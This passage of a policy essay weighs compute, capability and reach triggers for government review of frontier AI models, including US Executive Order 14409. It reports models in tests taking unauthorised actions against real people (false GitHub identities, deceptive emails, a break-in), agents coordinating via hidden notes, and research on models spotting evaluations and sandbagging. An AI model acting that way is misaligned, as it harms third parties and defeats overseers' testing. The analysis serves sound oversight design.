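They therefore want compute to serve as an "initial filter". Because the proxy is crude, it should trigger only duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify officials and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions could apply from the start if the developer may drop them when they prove unnecessary. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues also treat the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and add that the law needs a way to update it.

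On this view, regulators can use training compute to decide which models a developer must submit for review, but not whether the developer may release them. A 30-day government examination counts as further scrutiny, although it is a heavy requirement to base on such a crude proxy.

### Estimating the total

For an ordinary language model, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then means the parameters in use.

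Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far above the European threshold and 4% below the American one.

Officials can check the result against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the model would take about 500,000 chip-weeks at that speed. At 40% of the rated speed, 100,000 chips would take about 13 weeks. A developer that reported half the computation would have to explain how the chips were used for the other six or seven weeks.

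This main run is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If reinforcement learning adds 10% to the computation, the total rises to 1.056 × 10²⁶, and the model crosses the American threshold.

### What belongs in the count

In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model so often that measuring its compute again each time would be impractical. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was about 14%. But they cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.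 If those estimates are right, post-training's small share of the compute is a weak reason to ignore it.

Lawmakers have mostly taken the opposite approach. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning, and a recital in the EU's AI Act mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). Heim himself co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and point to the arrival of models trained to reason.

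Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, including teacher models and discarded training runs. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for a narrower method that leaves out discarded branches of development. The table applies different counting methods to the 400-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that a model of the same size generates the synthetic data at two operations per parameter per token.

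| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pre-training and writing the 6 trillion synthetic tokens it used | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pre-training and writing 60 trillion synthetic tokens, of which the developer kept 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pre-training and a failed first attempt that stopped a quarter of the way through | 1.20 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

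A failed training attempt adds little or nothing to what the finished model can do, so counting it makes the compute total a worse guide to capability. Casper and colleagues would count it anyway, because developers could otherwise move useful work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for it, but that figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model used as a teacher for V3.

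They would let a developer leave two things out of its compute total. The first is work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify this to an auditor. The second is open models and data that it got free from others. A company could exploit the second exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute already used, so they suggest that regulators might count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a company can keep its compute down by paying people to write data instead of generating it.

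Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little because the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10% difference in counting equals about 25 days of growth. That is a fair answer for a regulator watching the frontier, but the method decides whether the law applies to the developer at 9.6 × 10²⁵.

### When another company modifies the model

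The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover modified models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company that carried out the reinforcement learning would use less than that, so it would not become a provider.

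The result changes if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is then a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same reinforcement learning, at 9.6 × 10²⁴, would be nearly three times that. A company can therefore face a lower threshold because it knows less about the original model. If it crosses the threshold, it takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

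The one-third rule keeps most small firms outside the law's scope. It will also miss important changes if post-training can add as much capability as Heim and Koessler report while using a few percent of the original compute. Under the guidelines, the Commission still assesses case by case whether a change is significant.

### Article 51 and how to rebut it

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is then classified as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users.

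Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider doesn't have to delay the release while it waits for an answer.

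The Commission has considerable discretion. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the comparison with "the most advanced models" is deliberately broad because lawmakers expected it to change. This should help smaller developers over time. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today is over the threshold, but it could reasonably argue that its model is nowhere near the most advanced, since xAI's Grok-3 used roughly 20 times as much compute in early 2025. However, officials have to examine every such argument, so a threshold that is too low creates the kind of work that the filter was meant to save.

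### How many models cross each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They expected the world's total AI computation to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative total, with 90% ranges in brackets.

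| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges. This was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. It forecasts more than 200 by 2030.

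Actual counts lag behind the forecasts. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and 22 more that might belong there. It puts only two above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, for which it calls its estimate speculative. The list is too old to test the forecasts for 2026.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model near a compute threshold has crossed it. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers some of the figures from benchmark scores. In its own tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Officials using a compute trigger will therefore need developers to report their own totals.

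The forecasts suggest that an agency could handle the workload. Going by the medians, about 34 new models would cross 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, and three teams working continuously could give each a 30-day review. But both forecasts leave out at least some modified versions of the models they count. If each of the 34 had four later versions that also needed review, the agency would need 14 teams.

#### A line that moves with the frontier

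Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. They expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run, with little change from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges extend from 6 to 35. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of reviews fairly steady, but developers would have less control over whether it applies to them. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run and one company trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, models below 10²⁷ would no longer need review, though none of them had become safer. Regulators would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time, so that developers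 at least know what it is when they start training.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether the law should regulate systems by their computation and cost instead of their actual risks.

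Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a very crude proxy, but they reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the threshold, which is only to select models for a closer look. Transformer adds that if regulators measured the actual risks of every new model, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests, mostly on models that obviously don't pose those risks.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds, but it doesn't justify any particular number, and Hooker's point about obsolescence has held up well. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, costs $70 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The run would have taken less than 1% of that, so the threshold no longer picks out only the models that strain a leading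 company's resources.

### Gains in efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below even the European threshold.

Heim and Koessler answer that this happens gradually, so regulators have time to lower the threshold. But they also give reasons to raise it. As chips get cheaper, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so more small companies cross any fixed threshold. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless. It is therefore unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

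By 2025, efficiency gains were already complicating estimates of training compute. Epoch AI did not estimate the compute used to train Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores, because better methods would have made the estimate too high. Erben and colleagues would have regulators use compute only to identify the current frontier, because they concluded that using it to track a fixed level of capability will become increasingly difficult.

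Whether that is enough depends on what reviewers are looking for. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, and leaves aside how to deal with its spread to smaller models. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon is still dangerous when larger models exist. Its release may add less risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if earlier models were kept behind strong safeguards, a small model without them could add much more risk, and a threshold that rises with the frontier would miss it.

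### Distillation

Distillation avoids a compute trigger more directly. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the tokens takes another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 4.9 × 10²⁴. That is about half the European threshold, so the student would not trigger review even if the rule counted the compute used to generate its training data.

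The student model exceeds the compute threshold only if the count also includes the compute used to train its teacher. Casper and colleagues would include that compute when the same developer trained both models, but not when the teacher was someone else's open model. Counting every teacher's compute would cover that case, but it would also subject thousands of harmless small models that learned from a large one to review.

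Defenders of a compute trigger usually argue that the teacher model has already crossed the threshold, so reviewers have had a chance to find its dangerous capabilities. This argument works reasonably well when the student is weaker than a reviewed teacher and keeps the teacher's safeguards. It fails if the teacher comes from a country without review, or if the student's developer leaves the safeguards out. Distillation is common enough to matter. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, given their size, though it doesn't estimate how much they learned from larger models.

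### Computation at the time of use

A training total also leaves out the computation that reasoning models such as o1 use while answering. The model in the worked example uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as many. The extra reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change whether the model exceeds the training threshold.

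In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that this undermines laws that assume progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. He thinks Europe's 10²⁵ cutoff will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials need a cutoff to decide which models to examine. If capability comes increasingly from reasoning, they may examine the wrong ones. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier, which would make it harder for officials to rely on a short list of familiar developers.

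Caputo was writing when many people thought pre-training had stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many regarded OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 as a disappointment in February 2025, but argues that the race to scale up isn't over. Erben and colleagues agreed later that year that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. But the leading reasoning models were not small. Epoch AI believes o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute it estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European trigger would catch a model like that, though the American one might not.

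Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures fit a shift towards using more computation when models run, but they measure chip capacity, not how much of the models' improvement came from longer reasoning.

Transformer suggests that a law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even the compute used when the model runs, or could cover any model that performs about as well as those above the compute threshold. Counting reinforcement learning is practical because the developer finishes it before release. The developer can only forecast how much compute customers will use afterwards, and that amount can change whenever the developer raises a limit or a customer pays for more. Covering models with similar performance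 avoids the forecast, but someone then has to test each model to find out whether the rule applies.

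## The case for triggering on capability

People worry about what frontier models might do, such as break into a power company's network or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A capability trigger would cover any model that can do those things, whoever built it and however much computation was used to train it. Suppose one developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that is poor at hacking, while another uses distillation to make one that is very good at it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A compute trigger at 10²⁶ operations would send only the first model to review, while a capability trigger for hacking would send only the second.

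In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado uses this argument against the compute thresholds in American and European law. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly.

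A capability trigger also shows reviewers where to start. If a model qualifies because it completed a simulated attack on a company network, the agency knows it needs network security specialists, which it could not learn from a training total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under the earlier rule of thumb, a good capability trigger can justify a heavier duty than a crude proxy can, because it raises *p*, the share of covered models that are dangerous. But it is hard to tell which models meet the trigger before anyone has reviewed them.

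### Absolute and relative triggers

An absolute trigger is based on a specific task or score. For example, it might cover any model that can break into a simulated company network of a specified kind without human help. A relative trigger depends on how a model compares with its rivals. The EU's AI Act makes this comparison when it refers to "the most advanced models", as does any rule about "state-of-the-art" models.

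As models improve, the two kinds of trigger come to cover different models. The table shows this with five invented models on an invented hacking test scored from 0 to 100. The absolute trigger covers any model that scores at least 50, and the relative trigger covers any model within 10 points of the best at the time.

| Model | Release | Score | Best score at the time | Absolute trigger | Relative trigger |
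|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from a leading laboratory | January 2027 | 40 | 40 | Not covered | Covered |
| B, from a leading laboratory | July 2027 | 60 | 60 | Covered | Covered |
| C, from a smaller laboratory | July 2027 | 45 | 60 | Not covered | Not covered |
| D, from a leading laboratory | January 2028 | 80 | 80 | Covered | Covered |
| E, from a smaller laboratory | January 2028 | 62 | 80 | Covered | Not covered |

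The absolute trigger covers no models at first, then only the leading one, and eventually almost all of them. If models do become dangerous at a score of 50, the trigger isn't too broad, because E can do everything that made B worth reviewing. But the review queue still grows every year. The danger may also shrink as companies fix the weaknesses that such models exploit, and the trigger would then catch models that no longer need review.

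The relative trigger keeps the queue short but lets E through, even though E is better at hacking than B was. It also covers A, which can't yet do anything dangerous, and it would go on covering the leading models if progress stopped. As with a relative compute threshold, a rival's release can change the result. If a rival had released a model scoring 75 the week before B came out, B would have escaped review.

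The better choice depends on what the review is for. A relative trigger catches a dangerous ability reasonably well when it first appears, but only an absolute one will catch it as it spreads to weaker developers. Maldonado wants a definition that identifies both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", but these can be different models, as E shows. An absolute trigger with a fixed date for revision seems the safer compromise, because officials would have to decide openly that a score of 50 was no longer dangerous, whereas a relative trigger drops models with that score automatically.

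### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The main working example of a capability trigger is US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things, in consultation with other offices.

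The first was to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

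The government can examine a model during the 30 days before the developer's planned limited release to those other trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, says the cut is probably a good change because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

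The order's trigger is also narrow because its tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet the threshold. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would have the NSA check for both dangers. The order leaves open whether the cyber threshold should be absolute or relative.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Many observers had expected to read it because the order had classified the testing process and the threshold but not the framework.

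Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) specifies that these are cybersecurity capabilities. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a source says the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

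If these reports are right, a model must meet both a relative test and an absolute one to fall under the framework. Suppose national security risk starts at a score of 50 in the table. A would be exempt because it isn't dangerous, and E because better models exist, which leaves only B and D. Axios' sources did expect the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Leaving them out saves reviewers' time, but it means that the government would examine a dangerous ability when it first appears and perhaps not when a second-tier company reproduces it a year later. A loose reading of "state-of-the-art" would cover more of these later models.

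### How voluntary the review is

Developers can legally decline, because the order rules out any mandatory licensing scheme. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would immediately block an attempt.

The government has found other ways to apply pressure. The export-control directive against Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's launch and ten days after the executive order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The resulting shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The restriction lasted two weeks. RANE's *From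 Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI imposed it under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Both episodes came before the framework was finished. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But practice has varied. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

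Developers also have commercial reasons to take part. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that participation is a competitive asset because the government helps choose the trusted partners. Executives told TechTarget they expected business customers to treat a federal review as a sign that a model can be trusted, and to question companies that skipped it.

A leading American developer would therefore take a risk by refusing review of a model that is good at hacking. But the phrase "de facto licensing" overstates the evidence. None of these cases shows what would happen to a company that declined review under the August framework, and the two interventions in June may have reflected alarm about particular models.

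The White House has since added the voluntary accord of September 2026, whose controls and audits cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn towards corporate self-policing. The accord binds only the six companies that signed it, so it works more like a developer trigger than a capability trigger. CNA reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to aim for a board committee to review their compliance and committed to minimum standards for internal controls, both by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February.

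### Should the government publish the trigger?

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but objects to how much discretion the American process leaves to officials. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. Under her proposal, the government would publish the categories of capability that trigger review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA Director reaches a decision, but could keep the tests secret. If a review ran out of time, the model could be released unless officials invoked a specific legal power to prevent it.

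Her precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that bring a product under its rules, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A public threshold can therefore coexist with secret tests, but this is harder to arrange for AI capabilities. A company knows the length of its encryption key because it chose it, but it has to test its model to find out how well the model can hack. De Mooy's public screen would therefore have to use either training compute, despite its faults, or a public test.

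The NSA has good reason to classify its test tasks. If it published them, a developer could train a model to fail them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks the agency thinks AI can carry out. But those risks are a poor reason to leave companies guessing what "state-of-the-art" means.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued in their letter that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The three leading developers saw a draft, while the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A company that knows the rules can plan its launches around them. Nolan also reports a fear that customers will come to prefer models that look government-approved.

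However, a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. A company outside the framework also avoids a wait of up to 30 days, which Nolan notes could help firms trying to catch up. The likely losers are companies close to the threshold, which can't tell whether to prepare for a review. The letter's complaint is convincing for those companies, but measuring the incumbents' advantage would require evidence of lost sales or delayed launches.

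### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

A capability trigger is circular because someone must test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. This matters less if the first test takes much less work than a full review.

The American framework makes the problem worse by keeping the threshold secret. A developer must ask the government to find out whether its model is covered, as *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* observes. The order lets the developer ask during development, but officials reportedly told companies in August to submit models as close to launch as possible. A developer that follows this advice may not learn that its model is covered until a few weeks before the planned release. If it asks earlier, later training may change the answer.

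Another problem, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, is that a capability trigger rewards developers for not looking for the capabilities that would require review. The four main remedies each solve only part of the problem.

#### Predictions from smaller models

Developers usually train small models before using the same methods to train a large one. They could test the small models and extrapolate, which would give officials an estimate of the large model's capabilities before it exists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how the company predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but said that some abilities were still hard to predict.

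Dangerous tasks often have many steps, which makes such forecasts sensitive to small errors. Suppose a network attack takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *q*²⁰. At *q* = 0.80 that is about 1%, at 0.90 it is 12%, and at 0.98 it is 67%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in performance on the whole task. A forecaster who expects *q* to be 0.93 when it turns out to be 0.97 will predict a success rate of 23%, but the actual rate will be 54%.

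Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting how many steps of a task a model will complete instead of whether it will finish. Even so, a prediction is better suited to early notice than to a final decision. An agency could use it to book a review team, then check the prediction by testing the finished model.

#### Cheap screening tests

The government could require every developer above some low threshold to run a short automated test and send only the models that do well to a fuller assessment. This would address the cost most directly and also meet De Mooy's demand for a public screen.

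A public test quickly becomes less useful. Its questions end up in training data, which raises the scores of models that have merely seen the answers. A developer that wants to avoid review can also train its model to do badly on those questions. Officials could replace the questions regularly and keep some of them secret. They could also compare the results with the model's performance on related skills that the developer wants to advertise. For example, a model that is excellent at finding software bugs but very bad at exploiting them would deserve closer examination.

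#### Declarations with penalties

Tax authorities rely on taxpayers to declare their income and punish false returns. A review law could similarly require developers to declare whether a model meets the capability trigger. Developers know their models best, so relying on their declarations would cost the government little.

But the penalty has to be large enough. If review costs a developer *L* in delay and officials detect a false declaration with probability *d*, a fine *F* deters lying only when *d* × *F* > *L*. If, for illustration, a month's delay cost $100 million and officials detected one in four false declarations, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. The highest penalty in the three state laws is $3 million, which at the same detection rate would deter lying only if the delay cost less than $750,000. Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation add to the deterrent, but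 probably not by enough to make up the difference.

The law would also have to deal with developers that avoid finding out what their models can do, because a duty to declare only what a company knows rewards ignorance. Requiring developers to run specified tests and declare the results would remove that incentive, but it would bring back some of the cost that declarations were supposed to avoid.

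#### An outside body that classifies

The fourth proposal is to have someone other than the developer or the deciding agency assess which models meet the standard. Under the order, the NSA Director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they don't depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

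This would improve the classification, but it would still cost money and take time. It would also separate the assessors more clearly from the developer than from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that appointed the assessors would also contain the agency whose judgement they were checking.

The proposals work better together than alone. A developer could submit a forecast during training, run a cheap test at the end and declare the result, facing a penalty if the declaration is false. An outside body would rule on doubtful cases. If the tests are reliable, officials would then need to examine only a few models to decide whether the review requirement applies.

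### How reliable are the tests?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The actions included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters.

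The results are good evidence that both models could take such actions, but they are hard to turn into a measurement. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent observations. Comparing the two models would also require the number of attempts each one made. The institute's researchers say they still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

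The switched-off filters raise the question of whether a capability trigger should test the model alone or the product with its safeguards. Testing the model alone makes more sense for a trigger, because users may find ways around the safeguards, and the review itself is the place to judge whether they are good enough. That judgment can be contentious. According to RUSI, the directive against Fable 5 partly reflected a disagreement about a perceived flaw that might let adversaries get past the model's protections.

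Other tests in 2026 did not measure what their designers intended. A configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company, gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. At OpenAI, agents that struggled with their security tasks left notes for one another in an internal software repository, then shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A score from a test like that reflects what a group of agents can do together, although a customer with enough money could run a group too. A law would need to specify the tools, the number of agents and the amount of computation that testers must allow, because these can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

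Developers' classifications show that tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that set levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed it, because the company could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

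A trigger can follow the same principle and cover any model for which the developer cannot rule out the dangerous ability. Covering only models that have demonstrated the ability would exempt a model whenever its tests were inconclusive. The broader trigger is better for mandatory review, because a 30-day limit on review caps the delay for a harmless model, but it would be harder to defend for a ban.

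None of this evidence gives an error rate, because nobody has an independent list of which models are dangerous. We can still calculate the error from testing a model only a limited number of times. The table shows the chance that a model completes a dangerous task at least once, assuming independent attempts.

| Model's success rate per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 200 attempts |
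|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If officials give a model ten attempts at a task and look for one success, they will miss a model with a 5% success rate 60% of the time. A criminal who makes 200 attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once. Fifty test attempts reduce the chance of a miss to 8%, but each attempt at a long network attack takes time and computation. Whether a 1% success rate should count depends on how easily an attacker can try again and whether failed attempts alert the target.

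These figures depend on a model performing as well in a test as it does elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, though less reliably than people could. Other researchers have found that models behave better when they recognise a test. Most of that work is about whether models are willing to break rules, so it is weaker evidence that a model would hide a skill.

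If a model did underperform on purpose, the errors could grow considerably. If the model with a 5% success rate deliberately fails half of the test attempts it could have passed, its measured rate falls to 2.5%, and the chance that all 50 attempts fail rises from 8% to 28%. If it fails on purpose every time, no number of attempts will reveal the ability. Testers can partly guard against this by training a copy of the model to do the task as well as it can before they measure it. They need to be able to alter the model's weights to do this, which is much deeper access than a customer gets through an API.

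## The case for triggering on the reach of release

A reach trigger would use a model's number of users to decide whether it needs review. The argument for it is that the same model does more harm when more people use it, so a product used by hundreds of millions of people warrants scrutiny whoever made it. Developers can also count users far more easily than they can measure what a model is able to do.

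*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, develops this argument in most detail. It focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against one side of a political question, or gives slightly misleading answers about climate change, has little effect on any one user, but across millions of users these small effects could change what a society believes. This could happen without anyone misusing the model, and with a model well below the frontier, so compute and capability triggers could both miss it.

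Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they think its harms are almost certainly happening already, while experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are. It is plausible that harm is already happening, given how many people use chatbots, but the study doesn't measure how far any model has changed public opinion.

### How harm grows with reach

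Everyday harm, such as bad medical advice, grows in proportion to the number of users. A fault that seriously harms one user in a million would harm about 1,000 people among a billion users, but probably no one among 10,000.

Grave misuse is rarer. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a mass-casualty attack. A billion users would include about 100 such people, while 10,000 unvetted users would have about a one in 1,000 chance of including even one. Because a single successful attack could kill many people, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more useful than the number of likely attackers. The table calculates that chance from these invented rates, assuming that each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success.

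| Users | Expected cases of everyday harm | Expected attempts at grave misuse | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
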